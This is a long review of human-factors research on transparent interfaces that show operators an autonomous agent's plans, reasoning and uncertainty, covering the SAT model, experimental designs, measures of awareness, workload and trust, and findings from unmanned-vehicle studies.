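# Comparing transparent interfaces for autonomous systems, and what the comparisons can tell designers

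## What is a transparent interface, and why might it help?

A transparent interface is a display that shows the people working with a robot, vehicle or decision aid what it is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have tested such displays since about 2014, mostly with simulated systems and often with military tasks. They call a system an agent if it acts or gives advice with some independence. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or monitors it.

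*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports one such experiment. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions, and for each mission a simulated agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice. The most basic display showed only the plans, in wording such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". A fuller version added the reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic that presented factors such as vehicle speed, sensor coverage and the environment, with a wedge of the wheel for each factor.

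The agent's recommendation was wrong in three missions out of every eight, because of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Before each mission, the students received four messages with this kind of information, two of them relevant. A student who accepted Plan A every time would have been right five times in eight. To do better, a student had to notice when a message undercut the recommendation, which should be easier when the screen shows what the recommendation is based on. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the general idea. Suppose an agent plans around three constraints, and the operator knows that one of them no longer matters. An operator who can see the constraints on the screen can tell the agent to drop that one, but otherwise may never find out that a better plan was available.

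### Seeing into and seeing through

The word "transparency" is confusing because engineers also use it to mean nearly the opposite. A transparent exoskeleton follows the wearer's movements without resistance the wearer can feel. A transparent remote-controlled arm makes its operator feel as if they are handling the distant object directly. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018), a review of the term in robotics, calls transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word with several meanings packed into it.

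Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish two main meanings of transparency, "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". People see through a technology when they stop noticing it. They see into an agent when designers deliberately make its workings more noticeable, which is the sense that applies to the displays in these experiments. The two aims conflict. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, point out that seeing into a system takes conscious attention, whereas using a tool fluently requires attention to shift from the tool to the task. Anything a designer adds to expose the agent's workings therefore competes with the task for the user's attention.

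Even people who use "transparency" to mean "seeing into" disagree about whether it is a property of the interface or of the operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define it as how well the interface supports an operator's comprehension of the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of such things. The first definition is much more useful to an experimenter, who can change the interface and test whether the operator's awareness improves. Under the second, greater transparency would improve awareness by definition, so there would be nothing to test.

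Transparency also differs from explanation, at least as Endsley (2023) uses the words in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. Explanations help people understand how a system works and where its limits lie. But someone deciding in real time can't examine the factors behind every recommendation, and Endsley argues that information on the live display is more likely to help them. Live information can also reflect changes in a system's behaviour as it learns, which earlier training can't.

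### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Transparency is meant to solve what Endsley calls the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more automated and its automation more reliable, its supervisors become less likely to have critical information when they need it and less able to take over. A standard example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Lee and See recount in *Trust in automation* (2004) that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Endsley also cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly.

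One remedy would be to automate less and keep the person busy, but that gives up some of automation's benefits. Transparency seems to offer a way to keep them. Van de Merwe and colleagues use the phrase "free lunch" for the hope that it could ease the conundrum without this loss.

Endsley's own account of why supervisors lose track of automated systems gives a reason to doubt that transparency helps without trade-offs. Poor displays are one cause, but supervisors also grow complacent, and watching a system engages the mind less than operating it. A transparent interface improves the display but does not make an inattentive supervisor look at it. Endsley accepts that people who rely on the automation and attend to something else may miss a problem even when the transparency is effective, especially in continuous tasks such as driving or flying.

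### Awareness, workload and trust

The concept of situation awareness connects these displays to the conundrum. In Endsley's 1995 theory, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. For example, a fighter pilot might perceive three enemy aircraft, comprehend what they are probably there to do from their location and how close together they are, and project how likely they are to attack from their behaviour. Each level builds on the one before. An operator who works with an agent needs this kind of awareness of both the agent and the world around it.

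Workload is the mental effort a task requires. People have limited attention, so the more of it they use to read an agent's reasons, the less they have for the radio or the camera feed.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, two ideas that people confuse in everyday speech. They define trust as an operator's attitude that the agent will help achieve his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the agent's advice or leaving it in control. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automated system fully and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth.

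Trust calibration is the match between how far the operator trusts or relies on the agent and how capable the agent really is. Too much trust leads to misuse, as on the *Royal Majesty*. Too little leads to disuse, and here Lee and See's example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of what the controllers could have done for them. For an agent that gives advice, Chen and colleagues turn this into a small accounting scheme. Accepting correct advice is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting wrong advice is misuse, and refusing it is a correct rejection, provided that the operator then does the right thing instead. (Operators can also see that a plan is bad and replace it with another bad one, which the scheme counts simply as an error.)

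The aim is a high rate of both proper use and correct rejection. The student who accepts Plan A every time has a perfect rate of proper use but a correct rejection rate of zero. So a display isn't a success just because it makes people trust the agent more. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, and if the agent is unreliable, a good display ought to lower it.

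### What should the display show?

Most experimenters who wanted a principled way to decide what an interface should show have used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in April 2014. The model sets out what an interface must show about an agent to support each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed were based on it.

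Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For example, a map can show the agent's proposed route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the agent took into account. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle could reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. If the agent has passed over the nearest vehicle, the operator can see at a glance that that vehicle lacks the right equipment.

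Level 3 covers projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty. For instance, wide margins around a vehicle's projected path can indicate that the agent may not be able to follow the route exactly as drawn.

Although the SAT levels are numbered, Chen and colleagues say that they don't build on one another as Endsley's do. Each SAT level covers a different aspect of the agent, and not every task needs all three. An operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

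The levels are also not sharply separated. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They classify the icon that grows with a vehicle's speed of arrival as reasoning, although it is a small forecast. Two laboratories can therefore both say they tested "level 2" after showing their participants rather different things. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, an earlier review found that experimenters had interpreted the model differently, and that this may have affected their results.

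*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, had offered a broader model a year earlier. It divides transparency into information about the robot, called robot-to-human, and information about the robot's understanding of its human partner, called robot-of-human.

The robot-to-human side has four parts. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles it acts on, including whether it could ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. Lyons's example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who believes it is flying back to base will suspect a fault. The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions. If the operator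 knows that the robot combines satellite images with ground sensors, and then learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors, the operator has reason to take over navigation. The environment model covers the conditions around the robot, such as terrain, weather and hostile forces, and how they affect its performance.

On the robot-of-human side, a teamwork model shows who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model shows what the robot has detected about the operator's condition. For example, if the robot detects that the operator is overloaded, it might recommend that it temporarily take on more of the work.

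Much of the robot-to-human side overlaps with the SAT model, but the robot-of-human side has no counterpart in the 2014 version. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* sets out a later revision, the dynamic SAT model, which adds two-way communication between human and agent to fill that gap. Lyons also suggests that operators could learn the robot's purpose and analytical principles in training, before they use it, so the screen doesn't have to show everything. That seems a sensible division, but only one of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used Lyons's model. There is therefore far more evidence about screens than about training, and about what people see of the agent than about what the agent registers of them.

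### Why theory can't settle the matter

The argument for transparency has three steps, any of which could fail. The display improves the operator's understanding of the agent, better understanding brings the operator's trust into line with the agent's real abilities, and this leads to better decisions about when to use the agent.

The most obvious worry is workload, which Chen and colleagues themselves predict should rise as an interface shows more, since the operator has more to read and process. Lyons warns that too much information, or an unintuitive display of it, may confuse and frustrate people. But a display can also reduce work. If the agent calculates a plan's chance of success, the operator doesn't have to estimate it. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that judging an agent's performance may be easier with the relevant information in view. Both effects are plausible and could occur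 on the same screen. Neither model gives a way to tell which is larger, and the answer probably depends on the design of the display.

A less obvious worry is that showing a system's reasons could make operators too ready to accept its recommendations. Endsley notes that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information with it already in mind, which invites confirmation bias. If the reasons simply make any recommendation more persuasive, operators will accept more bad advice as well as more good advice, and an experiment that counts only the good advice they accept will show an improvement.

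Chen and colleagues ended their 2014 report by asking for experiments that compare transparent designs with one another, and for guidelines for designers based on the results. They also asked for tests in several domains, in case the effects depend on context, and for measurements of how the extra information affects workload.

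## How are transparency displays compared, and what is measured?

In most of the experiments, people carry out a simulated task with an agent that researchers have scripted to be wrong a set share of the time. The displays they use vary in how much they show of the basis for the agent's advice or actions.

In a typical study, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 students and members of the public in Western Australia chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. They saw three figures for each vehicle: how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would burn. The importance of each figure changed from mission to mission, and hazards such as thunderstorms on a vehicle's path raised or lowered its figures. A scripted decision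 aid called the Recommender did the same calculations as the participants and proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had 60 seconds to make each choice.

The Recommender sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. It was reliable on 90% of missions for about half of the participants and on 65% for the others. The plainer display showed bars with each vehicle's final scores. The fuller display also marked which hazards the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so a participant could notice that a storm on the map had no matching symbol on the bar. Participants with the plainer display could catch this mistake only by redoing the sum.

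Because the researchers script the agent, they know the right answer on every trial and can give everyone comparable errors. Gegoff and colleagues also matched participants in sets of four, one for each combination of display and reliability, and gave everyone in a set the missions in the same random order. But the researchers also decide what kind of mistakes the agent makes, which affects how much a display can help. The Recommender's mistakes were visible in its displayed working. In the Mercado experiment, the displayed information was always accurate, and the agent went wrong because of things it had not taken into account.

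In all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, each successive display kept everything in the one before and added more. For example, in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a scripted agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog. A third saw both, plus how many hours ago the fog had been reported. Comparing the last two groups shows what the time of the report adds for someone who already has the reason. It doesn't show what effect the time would have alone, and it can't separate the effect of that fact from the effect of having more to read.

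### One display per person, or all of them

In both of these experiments each participant used only one display, which researchers call a between-subjects design. Nobody's performance with one display can then depend on having used another. The drawback is that people differ in ability, and with small groups one display may happen to get the better participants. Wright and colleagues had 60 students and local residents, 20 for each display, and tested their spatial ability, control of attention and working memory to see whether such differences mattered. (They had recruited 76, but lost nine to equipment failures, and three more fell asleep.)

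In a within-subjects design, every participant uses every display. Researchers compare each person's results across displays, so they need far fewer people, which helps when participants are hard to recruit. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report dated November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators. On a desktop simulator, the aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and balancing fuel tanks. Simulated automation could take over a task when a model estimated that the aviator was overloaded. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for taking over, which the opaque display lacked. The researchers also varied whether the aviator had to agree to each handover, and every aviator did a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations.

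An aviator is more practised in the fourth session than in the first, and perhaps more tired. Researchers therefore use counterbalancing, giving different participants the sessions in different orders so that practice and fatigue affect every display about equally. Even with counterbalancing, an aviator who has studied the panel may still have a fair idea of how the automation makes its decisions after the panel is gone, which would make the results for the opaque display better than a newcomer's would be.

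### What the operator has to do

Van de Merwe and colleagues sort the 17 experiments by the operator's role. In six of them, the operator responded to proposals, as in the vehicle and convoy tasks. For example, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked the alternative landing sites that a flight planner recommended for aircraft that could not land at their planned destination.

In five experiments, the operator supervised the agent and stepped in when necessary. The tasks ranged in difficulty from putting a robot back on its track whenever it strayed to running a simulated nuclear plant and dealing with disturbances, which was done by licensed operators.

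In the other six, the operator only monitored and could not intervene. Some participants watched a robotic squad member over a video feed while looking out for threats, and others watched how a self-driving vehicle behaved.

A participant's role limits what researchers can measure. Someone who responds to an agent's proposal makes a decision that researchers can score as right or wrong. A supervisor may step in early, late or not at all, so researchers measure how quickly supervisors notice trouble and whether they reach the task's goal. Someone who only monitors makes no decisions about the agent, so researchers can measure only awareness, workload, opinions and performance on any side task.

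### Scoring the operator's decisions

When an operator accepts or rejects an agent's proposals, the basic scores are the rates of proper use (accepting correct proposals) and correct rejection (rejecting incorrect ones). Overall accuracy is no substitute for them because it also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose an operator accepts every proposal without looking at the display, and so scores 100% for proper use and 0% for correct rejection. The operator's accuracy is 62.5% if the agent is right on five trials out of eight, and 90% if it is right on nine out of ten.

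Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer or the other. For advice, a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the rate of correct rejection. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

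Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An operator who accepts wrong advice as often as right advice has a d′ of zero, whatever the overall acceptance rate.

Suppose people with a plain display accept 76% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Their d′ is 0.706 − (−0.126), or about 0.83. With a display of the agent's reasons, the figures are 89% and 30%, and d′ is 1.227 − (−0.524), or about 1.75. People are much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice with this display. A different display might only make the agent more persuasive, so people accept 89% of the correct advice but also 65% of the wrong advice.

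| Display (all figures invented) | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy, agent right 5 times in 8 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76% | 45% | 68% | 0.83 |
| Shows reasons | 89% | 30% | 82% | 1.75 |
| Merely persuasive | 89% | 65% | 69% | 0.84 |

The last two displays have the same rate of proper use, so a researcher who reported only that rate would call them equally good. Measuring sensitivity shows that people judge almost exactly as well with the persuasive display as with the plain one.

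In practice, d′ is awkward to use on advice because the z of 0% or 100% is infinite. The formula breaks down for an operator who never makes one of the two kinds of mistake, so researchers have to adjust extreme scores inwards. Such scores are common because the agent seldom gives wrong advice. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each participant and only six were wrong, so one mistake changed the rate of correct rejection by 17 percentage points. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, it can have given wrong advice on at most 12 of its 120 missions. The rate of correct rejection, which matters most for safety, is therefore usually the less precise of the two rates. Wright and colleagues calculated d′ for how well participants spotted threats around the convoy, but for the agent's advice they reported counts of right and wrong answers.

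Researchers also disagree about what should count as a hit. Gegoff and colleagues required participants to accept a correct Plan A and correctly judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, since Plan A could still be the better choice despite a small miscalculation. This is a good way to catch people who are right by luck, but it makes their hit rate a stricter measure than anyone else's. It also means the hit rate isn't directly comparable with their correct rejection rate, which required only that participants choose Plan B when it was right.

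Response time is hard to interpret. Gegoff and colleagues' participants took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision with the fuller display and 18.0 seconds with the plainer one, which the researchers counted as a benefit of the fuller display. Wright and colleagues had treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, reasoning that someone who has more to read yet decides faster may have stopped deliberating. Faster decisions are an improvement if people reject as much wrong advice as before, but otherwise they may mean that people have stopped checking.

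### Asking what people know, or how aware they feel

The best-supported measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the screen and asks questions that have right answers. Vogl and colleagues tested their aviators' perception by asking about the current state of the warning lights, their comprehension by asking which tasks the automation had recently taken over, and their projection by asking how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload.

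Answers are checked against the simulator, so participants can't score well just by feeling well informed. But the result is only as good as the questions. Asking when the next workload prompt will appear measures knowledge of the experiment's schedule, and a pilot who can't predict that may still have an excellent idea of what the aircraft will do.

Freezing also interrupts the work and is hardly possible on a real road. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the researcher asks the questions while the activity continues. Wright and colleagues similarly asked 18 questions during each half-hour mission, presented as requests for information from the convoy's commander. The obvious drawback is that answering questions adds to the operator's work.

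The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids these problems by having people rate themselves after the task. They rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. The usual total is understanding plus supply of attention, minus demand. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measures of awareness, most of them used in healthcare. They found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT and recommend it as current best practice, despite concerns about how easy it is to use.

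A study of helicopter crews working with drones shows how much the choice matters. *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) tested a prototype agent that helps a helicopter crew plan and carry out missions with several vehicles. Brand and Schulte (2021), in the same line of research, describe such an agent as an additional, artificial crew member. The agent estimates how busy the crew is and adjusts how much it helps. This makes it hard to follow, because the crew may not know why it has suddenly stepped in.

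Roth and colleagues used the SAT model to add symbols for the events that had justified the agent's intervention, for the projected outcomes and for the uncertainties. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that SAGAT scores improved with the added symbols and SART scores did not. Had the researchers used only SART, they would have concluded that transparency made no difference to awareness. (Van de Merwe and colleagues don't list this study among those that tested subject-matter experts, so it is not safe to assume that the participants were working helicopter pilots.)

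Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. That seems plausible, since people can't rate their knowledge of something they haven't noticed. Another possible explanation is that higher demand ratings lower the total score. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, a 2024 flight-simulator study of pilots with few flying hours, adding a second task lowered the average SART total from 21.5 to 18.0, mostly because the demand rating rose from 6.3 to 10.7. Ratings of understanding did not change significantly. So if a transparent display teaches people something but also gives them more to attend to, the two effects can cancel out in the total.

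Vogl and colleagues found the same split between the two measures among aviators. The aviators' SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection differed significantly between the transparent and opaque displays, but none of their three SART ratings did. These are only two studies, but they suggest that a finding of "no effect on awareness" deserves little weight if it rests on self-ratings.

A good measure of awareness doesn't replace a measure of performance, because an operator can know exactly what the agent is doing and still make the wrong decision about it. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, set out to test how closely awareness and performance are associated because of concerns that awareness may not capture enough of the mental processes behind performance.

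### Measuring workload

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of the task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they then see all 15 possible pairs of these six scales and pick the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight in the final score, which runs from 0 to 100 in Gegoff and colleagues' version. Vogl and colleagues skipped the weighting and took a simple average.

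People fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, so their ratings may reflect a general impression and miss a brief overload. The total score can also hide odd results on individual scales. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only two experiments in which workload rose with transparency. In one of them, the increase came mainly from the physical demand scale, although the transparent display had added only text. The researchers suggested that participants may have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

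A second task measures workload indirectly. If reading the agent's reasons uses up attention, people should do worse at something else, such as spotting threats on the convoy's camera feeds. This method doesn't rely on people's memory of how hard they worked. But people choose how to divide their attention, so a participant who neglects the display to watch the cameras will appear to have a low workload. Someone who clicks on everything will also find many threats, so Wright and colleagues counted false alarms too.

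Pupils widen with mental effort, so some researchers measure their size. But Wright and colleagues point out that pupils also respond to lighting, to the angle and distance of the screen, and to interest. This is a particular problem when comparing displays, because one with an extra panel may be brighter or darker than one without. Vogl and colleagues allowed for this by recording the aviators' pupils at rest for two and a half minutes in front of each display.

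Eye-trackers also record fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point. Longer fixations usually go with deeper processing, though studies of vigilance have also linked them to boredom and daydreaming. People naturally look longer at a screen with more on it, which is some evidence that they are using the new information but only weak evidence that it overburdens them.

These measures often disagree. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, the NASA-TLX scores were almost the same for both displays, but a measure of how efficiently the aviators handled their four tasks differed greatly. The researchers conclude that transparency made multitasking worse. But they also state that they reversed the sign of this measure so that higher numbers mean more workload, and if so, the averages in their table show better multitasking with the transparent display. The same table shows higher SAGAT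 projection scores with the transparent display, although their text reports higher scores with the opaque one. The direction of both results is therefore uncertain.

### Trust, reliance and liking

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Gegoff and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I trust the Recommender", on a scale from 1 to 5. Wright and colleagues used 12 statements and a scale from 1 to 7. Some people already trust machines more than others do, so Vogl and colleagues also measured their aviators' general attitude to automation beforehand and controlled for it statistically.

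Researchers can observe reliance directly by counting how often people accept the advice or timing how long they leave the automation on, but these measures still need interpreting. In half of Vogl and colleagues' sessions, the automation took over tasks without asking, so time spent under automation in those sessions can't show what the aviator wanted. The researchers also tracked how much the aviators looked at a task while the automation was doing it, and scored more looking as less trust. But looking more may have been sensible, because the researchers had set the automation to perform at only about 80% on most tasks.

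Usability scales measure how easy and pleasant people find a system to use. The most common is the System Usability Scale, which turns ten ratings into a score from 0 to 100. It is meant to measure the interface, but Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that people's ratings also reflect the agent's reliability. The fuller display raised the average score from 60.3 to 64.8. Making the Recommender more reliable, with no change to the displays, raised it from 56.3 to 68.7. Usability ratings were also strongly correlated with trust ratings, so a rise in both may reflect a single favourable impression.

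The convoy experiment shows why higher trust isn't a success in itself. Bhaskara reports that participants who saw the reason for each suggestion accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, but also gave the lowest ratings of the three groups for trust in the agent and for usability. Judged by the questionnaires alone, the display that best protected people against bad advice would have ranked last. Perhaps seeing the agent's reasons made participants more aware of its mistakes, in which case their lower trust was part of the benefit.

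Decisions can also improve without a detectable change in trust, as they did when Gegoff and colleagues' fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%.

A trust rating cannot show by itself whether trust is well calibrated. Participants gave the Recommender an average of 2.30 out of 5 when it was 65% reliable and 3.14 when it was 90% reliable. Trust rose with reliability, as it should, but nobody knows what rating would be correct for an agent that is right 65% of the time. To find out whether people trust an agent too much or too little, researchers have to look at which advice people accept and which they refuse.

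## Do displays of an agent's reasons help people judge its advice?

Showing an agent's reasons usually helps people accept its good advice, but it is much less clear whether it helps them reject bad advice. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which students chose between two plans for unmanned vehicles after a scripted agent had recommended one.

### Early experiments with unmanned vehicles

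Mercado and colleagues reported the clearest benefit in 2016. Student participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the two plans. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and a wheel of factors. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

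Bhaskara gives the rates of proper use and correct rejection. From these one can work out overall accuracy and d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong. (The last two columns are approximate, because they come from group averages.)

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 |
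| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 |

With only the plans on screen, the students barely beat the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting Plan A every time. Adding reasons raised proper use by 11 points and correct rejection by 12, so the students weren't just agreeing with the agent more often. Adding uncertainty raised proper use by only two more points, which may be chance, but it raised correct rejection by another 14. Bhaskara suggests that the uncertainty information encouraged people to question the agent. Each student saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so catching one more raised that student's correct-rejection rate by 33 points. The direction of these gains is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

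The students' workload and response times did not rise with the extra information, and they rated both fuller displays as more usable than the basic one.

The questionnaire measured trust in the agent's analysis of information separately from trust in its recommendations. Students trusted the analysis about equally with all three displays, which the researchers had expected because the displayed information was always accurate. They trusted the recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the recommendations were no better. This extra trust is less worrying because the students also accepted less wrong advice with the fullest display.

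Three of the same researchers then worked with Kimberly Stowers on similar experiments. Bhaskara describes a 2016 report in which all three displays gave reasons, for example that a particular aircraft was the fastest available. The second display added how well each plan was likely to do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The third also showed what the agent was uncertain about and what it had assumed instead, such as that a search would end quickly. Proper use was lowest with reasons alone and highest with the third display, but the third display also had the lowest usability ratings. The report included no significance tests for these results, so they may be due to chance.

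*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared displays with and without an agent's reasons. Participants defended a simulated base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. The simplest display was a map of the vehicles and their proposed routes. A second display added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added its uncertainties. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and calibrated their trust better, without a significant rise in workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to process.

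The researchers consider this delay minor, and for many tasks it would be. A few extra seconds hardly matter when someone is planning a search, but they might when the base is under attack. Either way, the Mercado experiment does not show that displaying reasons adds no time in general.

### The Australian experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have since run a series of experiments on a similar choice between two vehicles. The agent is the scripted Recommender, and most of the participants are students.

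*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes one of the first experiments, by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues in 2021, as finding that participants given more information about the Recommender agreed with it more, caught fewer of its mistakes and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. (Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment, which also tested confidence information, found that a fuller display improved accuracy.) Yet van de Merwe and colleagues cite what appears to be the same 2021 experiment as evidence that transparency makes decisions more accurate. Both descriptions could be true if they compare different displays, but the experiment is poor evidence for or against transparency.

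In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used payments to make mistakes cost more on some decisions than on others. Each participant used one of two displays and could pay to check the advice with a calculator.

On riskier decisions, participants checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. The fuller display did not make decisions more accurate. People who had it used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over risky decisions.

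Loft and colleagues count less checking and quicker decisions as benefits. That is reasonable if the display gave people the same answers the calculator would have. But one purpose of showing an agent's reasons is to help people find its mistakes, and there is no sign here that people found more.

### When the agent is often wrong, and when it rarely is

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the value of a fuller display depends on the reliability of the agent, called the Recommender. Even the plainer display gave some of the Recommender's reasons, such as which vehicle it rated better on fuel, but not its full calculations. The researchers didn't tell participants the exact reliability but described the 65%-reliable version as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90%-reliable version as highly reliable.

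With the plainer display, people who had the less reliable Recommender scored fewer hits than people who had the more reliable one, a large difference of about one standard deviation. With the fuller display, there was no detectable difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency can prevent disuse, which is when people reject good advice just because the agent has often been wrong before.

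That conclusion depends on the researchers' strict definition of a hit, under which accepting good advice counted as a failure if the person misjudged the accuracy of the Recommender's information. The fuller display makes errors in the information much easier to see, so it could raise the hit rate without changing how much good advice people accept. Some of what the researchers call disuse may therefore have been misjudged information. A different mix of missions doesn't explain the pattern, though, because they also found it among the 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability.

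The fuller display helped less with correct rejection, where there was no overall difference between the two designs. People with the fuller display correctly rejected 76% of the less reliable Recommender's bad advice and 65% of the more reliable one's. With the plainer display and the more reliable Recommender, the rate was 67%. So when the agent was usually right, seeing its reasoning didn't help people catch its rare mistakes. The fuller display may have made people's rejections more sensitive to the agent's reliability, but this is less certain because the interaction between display and reliability was not significant.

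People also made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, and they rated their workload lower, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6 for the plainer display. The workload difference is small, but it is evidence against the worry that more information must mean more work. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their icons and bars were easier to take in than the text used in most earlier experiments. Another likely reason is that the display saved participants some arithmetic.

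Correct decisions were fastest when the display was fuller and the Recommender more reliable. This combination also had the lower rate of correct rejection, so the researchers suspect that people with a reliable agent examined its working less closely. They could not confirm this because they did not record where people looked. Participants might instead have looked at the working and failed to understand it.

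### More agreement, or better judgement?

Two newer experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from people agreeing with the advice more often. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested 73 students and then 88 others with a Recommender that gave wrong advice on 20% of missions. The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to time, fuel and discoverability. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and its calculations.

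In the first experiment, the fuller display raised the hit rate, the share of correct advice that people accepted, from 88% to 92%. It did not significantly change the rate of correct rejection, which was on average highest with the plainer display. People had become more inclined to agree with the Recommender, but their d′ did not improve. This result looks much like that of the merely persuasive display in the invented example.

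The first experiment's design may have hidden a real benefit. Students had six seconds to study the mission before the advice appeared, and the two displays alternated unpredictably, which may have kept them from developing a routine for the fuller one. The second experiment dropped the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. Hit rates rose again and decisions became faster, but correct rejection still didn't improve, and the overall test for d′ narrowly missed significance.

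Practice seems to have mattered, however. In the first block, it made no difference which display people used. In the third and last block, people using the fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong, by 0.6 of a standard deviation. A short experiment may therefore underestimate how much a display can help someone who uses it every day. It may also be a poor guide to that person's habits after months with an agent that is nearly always right.

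Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments and found that, on average, the fuller displays did improve d′. The improvement came from accepting more correct advice, with no reliable change in the rejection of wrong advice and a stronger tendency to agree. Accepting more correct advice is useful, because rejecting good advice is also a mistake, but it does not address the concern of a designer whose main fear is that an operator will accept a rare and dangerous error.

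### What if the agent gives no recommendation?

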